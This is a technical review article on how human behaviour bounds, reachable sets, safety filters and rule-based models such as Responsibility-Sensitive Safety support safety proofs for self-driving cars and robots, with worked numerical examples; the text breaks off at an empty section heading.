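# Human behaviour models for safety assurance: how hand-designed, planning-based and data-driven predictors bound what people may do

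## What a bound on human action is, and what a safety proof does with it

A human behaviour model for safety assurance describes what people near a machine may do, precisely enough for engineers to use it in a proof that the machine will not hurt those people. Self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and factory arms all need one. The designers of a car know its brakes and steering well enough to compute where it can stop. They have no comparable equations for the cyclist in the next lane, so they assume, for example, that the cyclist cannot exceed some speed or will not turn across the car's path. The proof then covers everything the cyclist might do that fits the assumption, but it does not apply if the cyclist breaks it.

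The work grew out of control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems that change over time. Its main difficulty is deciding how much human behaviour to allow for. If the assumption lets people do almost anything, the machine must brake, stop or give way far more often than their actual behaviour requires, which researchers call conservatism. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. If the assumption is narrow, the machine can move more freely, but the safety proof no longer holds when somebody does something the assumption left out.

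### The predictive action bound

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the assumption a name and a mathematical form. Their predictive action bound is a function that takes the machine's current information and returns a set of human actions:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H} : \mathcal{Z}^{AI} \rightrightarrows \mathcal{A}^{H}$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}^{AI}$ is the set of the machine's possible internal states, and each state $z^{AI}$ summarises all the information the machine has gathered about the situation. For a car, that might be the positions and speeds of everyone in view and their movement over the last few seconds. $\mathcal{A}^{H}$ is the set of all actions open to a human, and the double arrow marks a function that returns a set. The maximally conservative choice is a function that returns all of $\mathcal{A}^{H}$ in every situation. Towards the other extreme, the function returns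 a smaller set, which Bajcsy and Fisac call normative because a designer can use it to rule out, for example, knowingly reckless behaviour.

The bound is a function of the machine's information, so the set of actions can differ between a pedestrian who faces the kerb and one who walks away from it. The function can also be constant, as in the rigid worst case that was the traditional choice. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) uses a set that lets a pedestrian stop, walk or run in any direction, but claims only that this set captures almost all human actions in the real world.

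The bound is easy to confuse with several similar things. The simplest is a forecast, which is a single predicted path. A forecast can be the best available guess and still offer no protection, because the person will nearly always deviate from it and it doesn't specify by how much.

A probability distribution over actions holds more information than a forecast, but it too is not a bound until someone picks a cutoff. For example, the predictor in Nakamura and Bansal's *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) outputs a Gaussian distribution over a driver's control actions at each future time step. A Gaussian gives every action some density, so it excludes nothing. A robot that plans only for the likely actions can confidently plan unsafe motions in situations that the training data hardly cover. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting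 and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) turns a distribution into a bound by keeping the actions whose probability exceeds a threshold, discarding the others, and treating those that remain as equally possible. The result no longer depends on the exact probabilities, which helps when they are somewhat wrong, but the bound fails if the person takes a discarded action.

The third thing easily confused with a bound is a tube of trajectories, the region a person might move through over the next few seconds. The bound limits what the person can do at each instant (accelerate, turn, stop), and the tube is calculated by running those actions forward through the laws of motion. The distinction matters because two proofs that start from the same bound can require very different amounts of caution.

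Finally, the operational design domain is the set of stated conditions and behavioural assumptions under which a system is meant to be safe. The term comes from the self-driving industry, where the list typically includes weather, roads and time of day. Hsu and colleagues extend it to any robot and include the behaviour of nearby agents, so the action bound is one entry among several. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example of aircraft collision avoidance, that entry consists of limits on the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply.

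### Two premises

With the bound in hand, the safety argument for a machine among people is short:

1. If the person stays within the bound, the machine can avoid harm.
2. The person stays within the bound.

Control theory proves the first premise, which is a mathematical statement about masses, speeds, brakes and sets and makes no claim about how people behave. The second premise is entirely about how people behave, and the human behaviour model has to support it. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) states that planning against a model ensures safety if the model captures all the actions that humans exhibit.

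The division answers the common complaint that formal guarantees promise "absolute safety" and so set an impossible standard. Hsu and colleagues regard this complaint as a basic misreading, since a guarantee only establishes conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure. That seems right as far as it goes, but anyone who accepts the proof and doubts the conclusion must then doubt the conditions. When a system operates among people, the most doubtful condition is usually the second premise.

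Designers are more likely to notice a bound that is too large than one that is too small. If it is too large, they see the machine hesitate every day, which wastes time and reduces comfort. If it is too small, there is no visible effect until a person acts outside it. Even then, an uneventful record proves little about whether the bound is large enough, since a person can leave it a hundred times when no car is near.

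A probabilistic guarantee weakens the first premise. It requires only that the chance of staying safe be at least $1-\delta$, for some small number $\delta$, given a distribution over behaviours, whereas a robust guarantee covers every behaviour in the set. Hsu and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent when $\delta$ is zero and the distribution covers exactly the same set. When $\delta$ is above zero, failures can happen even if every modelling assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but troublesome for a car, because severe events in driving are rare and a statistical assessment may miss them.

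### Forward reachable sets

The oldest way to use a bound is to compute the forward reachable set, which contains every state a person could be in by a given time if all their actions stay within the bound.

A person who walks at up to 1.5 m/s can move at most 3 m in 2 s. If the bound allows any heading, the person can end up anywhere in a disc of $\pi \times 3^2 \approx 28.3$ m². A bound that allows only headings within 45° of the direction of a distant goal, such as a bus stop further along the pavement, reduces this to a quarter of the disc, a sector of 7.1 m².

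A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, needs 2 s and 10 m to stop. A pedestrian who can head in any direction can cover 3 m in that time, so a car that can only brake must account for anyone within 3 m of its path. Under the goal-directed bound, this distance depends on where the pedestrian's goal lies. A person walking parallel to the road can veer towards it at 45° and move $3 \times \sin 45° \approx 2.1$ m sideways, so the car need not account for a pedestrian 2.5 m from its path. If the goal direction points away from the road by 45° or more, the bound rules out stepping into the road, and the car may pass at full speed however close the person is.

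That last case offers the main benefit and also the main danger. Nothing about the car has changed between the disc and the sector, so all of the gained efficiency comes from a claim about one person's intentions.

A second weakness of forward sets, unrelated to the human model, is that they grow quickly. At 4 s the disc already covers 113 m². In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) trace the resulting conservatism to what they call an open-loop outlook. The planner looks for a path that avoids the whole set, ignoring that the machine will keep observing the person and can respond later. In practice engineers keep the horizon short and recompute often, but safety still depends on the planner finding a new path in time.

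### Backward reachable tubes

The alternative is to work backward from the collision. The backward reachable tube contains all joint states of the person and the machine from which some human behaviour within the bound forces a collision within a time horizon, whatever the machine does. If the joint state is outside the tube, the machine can avoid a collision for at least that long.

The word "tube" distinguishes it from the backward reachable set proper. In the definitions of Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, the set collects states that lead to a collision at exactly the end of the horizon, and the tube collects states that lead to one at any moment up to then. For safety the tube is the useful object, since a collision after one second is no better than a collision after two. (Many papers, Leung and colleagues' among them, write "set" and define a tube.)

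The example of the car and the pedestrian shows how much the change of direction saves. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the pedestrian either stands still or walks straight towards the road. The car is 4.5 m long, reacts instantly, and can hold its speed or brake but cannot swerve.

Suppose the car is 40 m short of the line where the pedestrian would step out. At 10 m/s it clears that line after 4.45 s, and in that time the pedestrian can cover 6.7 m. A planner that has to avoid the forward reachable set from the outset therefore cannot plan to drive past anyone within 6.7 m of the path. But the car can still stop short of the line as long as it is at least 10 m away, so it can drive on until then while monitoring the pedestrian. From 10 m it takes 1.45 s to clear the line, during which the pedestrian can cover 2.2 m, so the car can safely continue if the pedestrian is further away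 than that and must brake otherwise.

For a car travelling at 10 m/s, the tube consists of the states in which the car's distance $d$ from the line is less than 10 m and the pedestrian is within $0.15\,(d+4.5)$ metres of the path, or about 1.4 m at $d = 5$. The same any-heading assumption about the pedestrian's sideways movement that ruled out everything within 6.7 m now rules out only a thin wedge, because the calculation includes the car's ability to react.

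### The game and its value function

Few real problems can be solved with this kind of arithmetic. The general method treats the encounter as a game between the machine and an imagined adversary, who picks the person's actions from within the bound and tries to cause a collision. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's equal loss. The adversary provides a way to check every behaviour in the set at once, because a machine that can avoid a collision under the worst behaviour can avoid one under all the others. The method does not assume that real people try to cause collisions.

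The adversary also sees the machine's action at each instant before choosing its own. Bansal and colleagues explain that this advantage does not require a real opponent who reacts to the machine, because the proof has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for the action the machine has just chosen.

"Does a collision happen?" is a yes-or-no question, and such questions are awkward to compute with. The standard trick is to replace it with a question about distance: how close will the two get, if the machine does its best and the adversary its worst? The answer, for each starting state, is the value function $V$. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, give the equation it must satisfy, a version of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. In shortened notation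 it reads

$$\min\big\{\,\partial_\tau V + H,\;\; \ell - V\,\big\} = 0, \qquad V = \ell \;\text{ when } \tau = 0,$$

$$\text{where}\quad H = \max_{u_R \in \mathcal{U}_R}\; \min_{u_H \in \mathcal{U}_H}\; \nabla V \cdot f(x,u_H,u_R).$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the joint state of person and machine, for instance both positions and speeds.
- $\tau$ is time, which runs from $-T$ (now, with $T$ seconds to go) up to 0 (the end of the horizon).
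- $\ell(x)$ is the safety margin in state $x$, usually a distance. It is positive when the two are apart and zero or negative when they collide.
- $V(x,\tau)$ is the smallest margin that will occur between time $\tau$ and the end, under best play on both sides.
- $\partial_\tau V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes with time alone, and $\nabla V$ lists its rates of change in each direction of the state. The dot multiplies that list by $f$, entry by entry, and adds up the results.
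- $f(x,u_H,u_R)$ is the velocity of the joint state when the person takes action $u_H$ and the robot takes action $u_R$.
- $\mathcal{U}_R$ and $\mathcal{U}_H$ are the sets of actions open to each.
- $H$, the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which the players' movement changes $V$ when the robot pushes it up and the adversary, who moves second, pushes it down.

The outer minimum covers two cases: either the present margin is the smallest there will be, so $V=\ell$, or the worst moment lies ahead, so the first term is zero and $V$ stays constant along best play. The computation starts at $\tau=0$, where no time remains and $V$ is the present margin, and steps backwards. The backward reachable tube is then the set of states where $V(x,\tau)\le 0$. The same calculation gives the robot's best evasive action, which is the $u_R$ that achieves the maximum in $H$.

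The human model enters these equations only through $\mathcal{U}_H$, the set of actions in the inner minimum. Traditionally, this set contains everything the person is physically able to do. Tian and colleagues use a smaller set, which shrinks the tube. Adding actions to the set can enlarge the tube but never shrink it, because an adversary with more options can always do at least as well.

A bound that varies with the machine's observations can widen too late. Tian and colleagues compute the tube from the current set and recompute it when new observations arrive, and their set widens when the person stops behaving as the model predicts. Suppose the bound excludes stepping out, so the car is travelling at full speed 5 m from the line, with a pedestrian 1 m from its path. The pedestrian then turns towards the road, and the bound reverts to any heading. The state is now well inside the 1.4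 m wedge, and no action by the car can guarantee safety. Bajcsy and Fisac's formulation can deal with this in principle, because their equation applies the bound afresh to each future internal state, so the machine plans for changes in its own bound. It then has to compute over all the internal states that future observations could produce, which is a much larger space.

*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the sign of $V$ to identify unsafe states requires a condition that much of the literature overlooked. The velocities that the adversary can produce must form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two available velocities is also available. A bound such as "the driver will swerve hard left or hard right, but never go straight" breaks this condition. In the paper's counterexample, a point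 drifts steadily towards a tiny obstacle straight ahead. The machine can push it sideways with any strength from −1 to 1, while the adversary must push with exactly −1 or exactly +1. $V$ is zero at the start, so the usual theorem counts the state as unsafe, but the machine can escape. It does nothing at first, and the adversary, which must always push, sooner or later knocks the point off its line. The machine then pushes at full strength in the same direction, and the adversary can at most cancel that push. The problem affects only states where $V$ is exactly zero, and in this example the theorem errs towards caution. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about it right away.

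Computing power is the more pressing limit. The classical method stores $V$ on a grid that covers every combination of state variables, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware. Its example of a single car on a race track, with five variables and no other road user, already needs a grid of some 159 million points. Each extra pedestrian adds at least two position variables. Above the limit, engineers train neural networks to approximate $V$, and any error in the approximation carries over to the first premise.

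Within those limits, the method works on real vehicles. Leung and colleagues tested it in a full-scale car, with two cars starting side by side and having to swap lanes within a short distance. They assumed the same limits on power, steering and friction for the human-driven car as for the robot car, so their bound allowed almost anything such a car can do. The robot car avoided collision even when the other car moved carelessly or with intent to collide. This is good evidence for the first premise but has little bearing on the second, because a driver can hardly violate a bound that wide. Assuming equal limits also made the problem easier. If the human's car is faster or more agile than the robot car, the unsafe region may keep growing as the horizon lengthens, and the guarantee then holds only for the horizon the engineers chose.

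### Safety filters and the conditional theorem

A machine that always followed the game's winning strategy would be safe but nearly useless, because that strategy only maximises distance from harm. A safety filter avoids this by adding a layer that lets the machine's planned action through if safety can still be kept afterwards, and otherwise replaces it. The planner can then pursue speed, comfort or any other goal without regard to safety.

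A state can satisfy every rule now and still make failure unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. They distinguish the constraint set, where no failure has happened, from the safe set, where the machine can still prevent failure for all future time. A filter that intervenes only at the edge of the constraint set would act too late.

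Bajcsy and Fisac describe a filter as three parts. The fallback policy is a way of acting that aims only to avoid failure, such as braking hard in lane. The monitor checks whether the fallback would still succeed after a candidate action, and returns a number that is negative if it would not. The intervention scheme passes the candidate when the check succeeds and substitutes a safe action when it fails. Write $\Delta$ for the monitor, $\pi_{f}$ for the fallback, $a^{H}_t$ for the person's action at time $t$ and $\mathcal{F}^{AI}$ for the set of internal states in which the machine assesses that a failure may have occurred. Their theorem then reads:

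$$\text{if } \Delta\big(z_0^{AI}, \pi_{f}(z_0^{AI})\big) \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; a^{H}_t \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z_t^{AI}) \text{ for all } t, \;\text{ then }\; z_t^{AI} \notin \mathcal{F}^{AI} \text{ for all } t.$$

The machine starts in a state from which the fallback would keep it safe against every allowed human behaviour. At each step, the planner proposes an action. If the fallback would still work after that action, whatever allowed thing the person does next, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, the filter applies the fallback, which by assumption leads to another state from which the fallback works. Either way, the fallback still works at the start of the next step, so the machine stays safe indefinitely, however bad the planner is. A poor fallback doesn't reduce safety either, but it confines the machine to a smaller region and makes the filter intervene more often.

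The proof holds only if the person stays within the bound. A single action outside it may put the machine in a state from which the fallback fails. Often no collision follows, but the theorem no longer guarantees safety after that action.

The proof also depends on the monitor being right about the fallback, which is a strong demand on a component that engineers may have trained on simulations. Its conclusion covers failures only as the machine represents them. A car can detect a collision directly, but Bajcsy and Fisac want to extend filters to chatbots, where the harm may be psychological and the machine may never detect it. They concede that with learned components the field will probably have to rely on statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which are weaker than the hard if-then certificates available elsewhere in engineering.

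How the filter intervenes also affects how much conservatism people notice. The simplest scheme switches to the fallback at the boundary of the safe set and switches back afterwards. It intervenes least often, but Wang and colleagues warn of chattering, erratic control when the planner keeps driving the machine back to the boundary. Leung and colleagues' filter starts to act slightly before the boundary. A hundred times a second, it restricts the steering and braking controller to actions that do not reduce $V$, and the controller picks the one closest to the original plan. Predictive safety filters, which Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) review in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, do not need a stored value function. At every step, they search for a backup trajectory that ends somewhere known to be safe, and they allow the desired action if such a trajectory exists. This replaces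 a large computation in advance with a smaller one repeated on the road. All these designs still need a set of human actions to guard against when the uncertainty is about a person.

### Where the set comes from

Bajcsy and Fisac sort the sources of such sets into three families. In hand-designed models, an engineer writes down the limits, based on physical capabilities such as top walking speed or conventions such as traffic rules. Planning-based models assume that a person tends to choose actions that serve a goal, and include the actions that are likely enough under that assumption. Data-driven models fit the set to recordings of what people did. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and Bajcsy, 2017) gives an early example, and Nakamura and Bansal's method, which uses a neural network trained on traffic, is a later one.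 In the walking example, the disc follows from a hand-designed limit on walking speed alone, while the 45° sector could come from a planning-based theory about where the person is going or from recordings of a thousand pedestrians who passed the same spot.

*Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), a survey of the wider prediction literature, similarly divides methods into physics-based, planning-based and pattern-based. It classifies predictors by how they represent the causes of motion, but turning any of them into a bound also requires someone to decide which actions to leave out.

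The families overlap. Tian and colleagues model a driver as a player in a game with the robot car, which makes their method planning-based, but they note that their noisy version of the player suits rewards that an algorithm has inferred from recorded driving. With such rewards, the second premise rests on both the theory and the recordings. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* combines hand-designed and planning-based modelling, because it describes a person making a choice but its designers specify part of that choice by hand. They list a few backup actions, such as braking while steering to one side, that they believe a person always considers taking to avoid an accident.

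## Hand-designed bounds: physical limits, traffic rules and standards

An engineer who writes a bound by hand must first decide what "may do" means. A driver on a two-lane road can swerve into oncoming traffic in about a second, but almost no driver ever does. A self-driving car that guards against this swerve cannot drive past any oncoming vehicle, while a safety proof that leaves it out assumes that other drivers will keep to their lane. A bound can come from physical limits on what a body or vehicle can do, or from traffic rules, which cover what people can reasonably expect of each other. Most hand-designed bounds combine the two, and a number that looks like a physical limit is often an expectation about behaviour.

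### Physical limits

The usual method is set-based prediction. It starts from a road user's measured position and velocity, caps their speed and acceleration, and computes the forward reachable set. Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), apply it to cars. Tyres can grip only so hard, so a car's total acceleration stays below some $a_{\max}$, whether it comes from braking, turning or speeding up. If that is the only limit, a car that starts at position $s_0$ with velocity $v_0$ must be inside the following disc after $t$ seconds:

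$$\text{centre} = s_0 + v_0\,t, \qquad \text{radius} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\max}\,t^2.$$

The disc is centred where the car would be if the driver did nothing. For a car at 20 m/s with $a_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², the radius after 1 s is 4 m, enough to reach the next lane. After 3 s it is 36 m, enough to cover the road and the pavements on both sides. Althoff and Dolan's other physical limit, engine power, shortens the disc at the front but barely narrows it. Physical limits alone are therefore useful for about a second, but the car needs 2.5 s to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s².

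The method works better for pedestrians because they are slower. *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* (Liu, Roehm and colleagues, 2017) caps a pedestrian's speed at 2.0 m/s and acceleration at 0.6 m/s², and keeps only the positions that satisfy both caps. If someone is walking at 1.4 m/s, the speed cap alone allows them to be anywhere within 3.2 m of their starting point after 1.6 s, a disc of 32 m². With the acceleration cap added, they must be within 0.77 m of a point 2.24 m ahead, a disc of 1.9 m². Both figures ignore body width and measurement error. The smaller disc allows a robot to drive beside or behind this person, which the larger one would rule out.

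The robot carries out a command only if it could still stop afterwards without entering anyone's reachable set. This requirement, called passive safety, allows a person to walk into a stopped robot. Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated hall of 24 by 30 m with 25 or 60 pedestrians. They compared it with a fixed safety field of the kind that standards for personal care robots prescribe, and with a planner that assumes everyone may move at full speed in any direction. The table gives the robot's mean crossing time in seconds.

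| Crowd and direction | Current velocity used | Fixed safety field | Full speed, any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, with the flow | 22.4 | 37.9 | 34.3 |
| Light, across it | 26.3 | 35.7 | 40.0 |
| Light, against it | 52.3 | 74.8 | 116.1 |
| Dense, with the flow | 26.0 | 96.0 | 108.0 |
| Dense, across it | 37.8 | 76.9 | 114.2 |
| Dense, against it | 159.2 | 251.5 | 519.5 |

The robot never hit anyone while moving under any of the three methods. This is weak evidence of safety because the simulated pedestrians tried to avoid the robot. The gain in speed is clear, but it is smallest in absolute terms in dense crowds, the hardest case, where even the best method averaged 0.15 m/s.

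Liu and colleagues took video of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich and checked whether each one stayed inside the predicted set for 1.6 s. The pedestrians did so in 19,843 of 20,084 test cases (98.80%). In 229 of the failures, the pedestrian exceeded the model's speed cap of 2.0 m/s, which came from an outside source. In the other 12, the pedestrian changed direction too fast for the model's acceleration cap. That count may understate how often such failures happen, because Liu and colleagues derived the acceleration cap from the same video. They conclude that the model suits closed sites such as production plants, where an employer can require people to walk.

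The 2.0 m/s speed cap is hardly a physical limit, since anyone in reasonable health can exceed it. Using it amounts to predicting that nobody will run. The acceleration cap is not a firm limit either. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) uses 1.0 m/s² by default and 2.0 m/s² for a trial in a car park. Over 1.6 s, the three acceleration caps in these two papers give radii of 0.77, 1.28 and 2.56 m for the same pedestrian.

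### Approach speeds in machinery standards

Liu and colleagues took the 2.0 m/s from ISO 13855, an international standard for placing light curtains, pressure mats and other safeguards around factory machines. Its central quantity is the separation distance, which is the gap needed between the sensor and the danger so that the machine stops before a person arrives. In simplified form it is

$$S = K\,T + D,$$

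where $K$ is the person's approach speed, $T$ is the time from detection until the machine is safe, and $D$ allows for how far somebody can reach past the sensor before it reacts. The 2010 edition used 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm. If a press needs 0.5 s to stop, the walking speed gives 0.8 m plus $D$.

The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), adds a dynamic separation distance for moving hazards, with a separate calculation for when a person's direction of approach is unknown. The standard protects people aged 14 and over, and it does not consider running, jumping or falling. ISO justifies the approach speeds by long practical experience and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. For example, someone running at 4 m/s would cover 2 m in the 0.5 s the press takes to stop.

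ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, makes a similar assumption about how fast people walk. Its 2025 edition absorbed an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Under that specification, a robot that relies on distance for safety must be able to stop before an approaching person reaches it, assuming the person walks at 1.6 m/s unless the system measures their actual speed.

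These exclusions are easier to defend in a factory than they first appear, because the employer can make the workplace fit the bound by deciding who comes in, training them, and putting up a fence or forbidding running. A delivery robot's owner has no such control over a pavement. The Zurich test applied a factory constant to the public, and most of the people who broke it were simply in a hurry.

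### Traffic rules as limits

On a road, traffic law sets some of the limits that an employer would set in a workplace. Althoff and Dolan take three further limits from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that harmonises traffic rules between countries. They assume that other drivers will not exceed a set speed, reverse in a lane, or leave the road or their side of it. These limits shrink the 36 m disc by removing everything outside the lanes a driver may legally use.

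Koschi and Althoff extend the list to eleven limits and give a legal or physical source for each. The limits include priority at junctions and a ban on merging too closely in front of the self-driving car. The algorithm computes the region each limit allows and keeps the overlap. Unlike most other models of people, this one stays safe when it is incomplete. If the engineers leave out a rule, such as one specific to a country, the predicted region is larger than necessary and the car is more cautious, but the proof still holds.

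The proof then establishes legal safety, meaning that the car does not cause a collision. It cannot rule out all collisions, because a car stuck in a traffic jam cannot avoid being hit from behind. Koschi and Althoff anticipate the objection that engineers should not decide which behaviour is acceptable. They answer that the law has already decided, and that guarantees under legal assumptions are better than no guarantees. This justifies using the law to assign blame, but it is less convincing as a reason to use the law for prediction, because laws describe how people ought to behave. Koschi and Althoff partly concede this, since their settings allow other drivers to exceed the speed limit by 20% and their pedestrian model can allow for jaywalking.

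They also plan for people who break the rules outright. At every planning cycle the software checks each road user against each limit. When it finds a violation, it relaxes that limit for that person only:

- A numerical cap rises to the measured value plus a margin. If a driver is doing 30 m/s where the limit is 20, the speeding factor goes from 1.2 to 1.6.
- A yes-or-no rule switches off. Once a car reverses, the software no longer assumes that it drives only forwards.
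- Lane rules relax in steps, first to allow neighbouring lanes, then lanes for oncoming traffic, and finally anywhere off the road.

CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a tool that implements the method, handles violations the same way. Each relaxation enlarges the region the person might occupy and leaves the self-driving car less room.

Althoff and Dolan tried an early version on a converted Cadillac at a former steel works in Pittsburgh. The car performed a double lane change around an obstacle 27 times at 7.5 m/s. The obstacle and two other cars were simulated for safety. The car follows a new plan only after checking it against the predicted regions, and every plan ends in a safe stop. With an oncoming car 110 to 120 m away, the check passed. At 85 to 95 m it failed, and the car kept to its previous plan and stopped behind the obstacle. In a third scenario, the oncoming car left its lane 5.9 s into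 the manoeuvre. The software dropped the lane rule for that car, and the check confirmed that the self-driving car could brake to a stop in time. The calculation took 4.2 s for a manoeuvre of 7.5 s. Althoff and Dolan estimate that an emergency, such as a child stepping into the street, would require an answer within about 0.1 s.

By 2019 the prediction was fast enough for public roads. Koschi and Althoff ran it in a BMW on four drives along a 17 km route near Munich, where it made 163,715 predictions for detected road users and objects. In earlier tests on recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, the true path had always stayed inside the predicted set. On the live drives, however, the software had to raise the acceleration cap for 6.91% of pedestrians and the speed cap for 5.83%, in one case to 6.78 m/s. It also dropped the rule about staying on permitted roads for 31% of cyclists.

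Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these violations to measurement errors and gaps in the map, such as a missing cycle lane, though some people did break the rules. A limit that fails because the map is wrong still counts as a failure in the proof, and the car has to be more cautious as a result. In one case the software could find no safe path at all, because it lacked the information that an oncoming car had to give way and the map had no lane for a cyclist alongside. These drives also tested only the prediction in real time. The researchers planned the car's path offline afterwards because they did not yet have approval to let it drive itself.

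Dropping a rule only after someone breaks it can come too late, as with the pedestrian who turned towards the road in the earlier example. Suppose two cars approach each other at 20 m/s, and the oncoming one crosses the centre line when they are 60 m apart. The self-driving car drops the lane rule and brakes at 8 m/s². If the other driver keeps coming, the cars meet 1.8 s later, with the self-driving car still moving at 5 m/s and the other at 20 m/s. The self-driving car crashes even though it has kept legal safety throughout. In *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways*, Pek, Koschi and colleagues study cases where somebody breaks an assumption while the machine is carrying out a plan it has already verified. They compute a point of no return to compensate for the lost guarantee.

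A bound must also cover people the sensors cannot detect. Koschi and Althoff place phantom road users at the edge of the car's field of view and let them do anything the rules allow. A phantom pedestrian can have any heading and any speed up to 2 m/s. On the Munich drives there were more phantoms than detected road users and objects, 211,863 in total. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) aims to reduce the number of phantoms while still covering the worst case. It keeps a hidden road user only if some physically possible history would have kept them out of sight in all the earlier frames too. For example, if a car's sensors have had both ends of a 10 m lorry in view for 2 s, no cyclist can have been riding steadily behind it at more than 5 m/s, because they would have come out by now. Using the earlier frames shrinks the bound without any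 further assumption that people will behave well.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known rule-based model, puts limits on the self-driving car itself. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns duties that careful drivers recognise, such as keeping a safe distance, into formulas. A car that obeys them should never cause an accident, provided that other people stay within certain reasonable limits, which serve as the model of human behaviour in RSS.

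One example is the following distance between two cars. A rear car at speed $v_r$ follows a front car at speed $v_f$, which suddenly brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking the model allows. The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$, and then brakes at $b_r$ or more. In this example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with $\rho$ = 1 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_r$ = 4 m/s² and $b_f$ = 8 m/s².

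1. During its response, the rear car travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 = 20 + 1 = 21$ m and reaches $v_r + a\rho = 22$ m/s.
2. While braking, it travels another $(v_r + a\rho)^2 / 2b_r = 484/8 = 60.5$ m.
3. The front car stops after $v_f^2 / 2b_f = 400/16 = 25$ m.

The rear car must start far enough back to absorb the difference:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} = 21 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ m}.$$

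(If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The formula also presumes that the rear car brakes no harder than the front one. Otherwise the gap can be smallest while both are still moving, and Koschi and Althoff give a separate expression for that case.)

At 20 m/s, 56.5 m is a gap of 2.8 s, well above the two seconds that driving instructors commonly teach, so other drivers will keep merging into it. The obvious remedy is to assume that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², because drivers rarely brake harder. Its stopping distance is then 33.3 m, and the required gap falls to 48.2 m. With cars 4.5 m long, a lane would carry about 16% more cars per hour at this shorter gap.

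Suppose a child runs out and the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the assumed 6 m/s². The rear car needs 81.5 m to stop but has only 73.2 m, even though it kept a safe distance according to its own model. In the worst case, it hits the stationary car at 8.2 m/s (29 km/h). The manufacturer benefits from the lower assumption because the car feels less timid, but the people in both cars bear the risk. Those in front did nothing wrong and had no say in the assumption.

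The crash also requires the rear car to perform as badly as the formula permits. If the rear car merely holds its speed while it responds, it needs a gap of $20 + 50 - 25 = 45$ m, so 48.2 m is enough even when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². This is a reason to set $a$ to zero instead of relying on the assumption about the driver in front. Setting $a$ to zero shortens the required gap by 11.5 m and assumes nothing new about that driver. Engineers can programme the car not to accelerate when it is close to the minimum gap, and they can test that it does so. The assumption about the driver in front shortens the gap by only 8.3 m, and nobody can enforce it.

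Koschi and Althoff use almost the same arithmetic to calculate the safe distance that other drivers must leave for the self-driving car, and they remove from the prediction any merge that would violate it. They have to choose the smallest plausible distance, because an overestimate would also remove legal merges.

RSS covers fewer situations than reachable sets because someone has to write a formula for each type of encounter. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* criticises the original proposal for formally covering only a limited number of scenarios. Orzechowski, Li and Lauer (2019) combine the two approaches in *Towards Responsibility-Sensitive Safety of Automated Vehicles with Reachable Set Analysis*. In such a combination, RSS provides the limits on reasonable behaviour, and the reachable sets apply them to the specific road layout.

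Who should pick the constants is still largely open. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to consider, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It leaves the values to developers and regulators. UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane keeping, does fix some numbers. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s and the time to collision exceeds

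$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. At 10 m/s, that comes to 1.18 s, or a gap of about 12 m. A driver who cuts in closer is outside what this test requires the car to handle.

### Assumed evasive action

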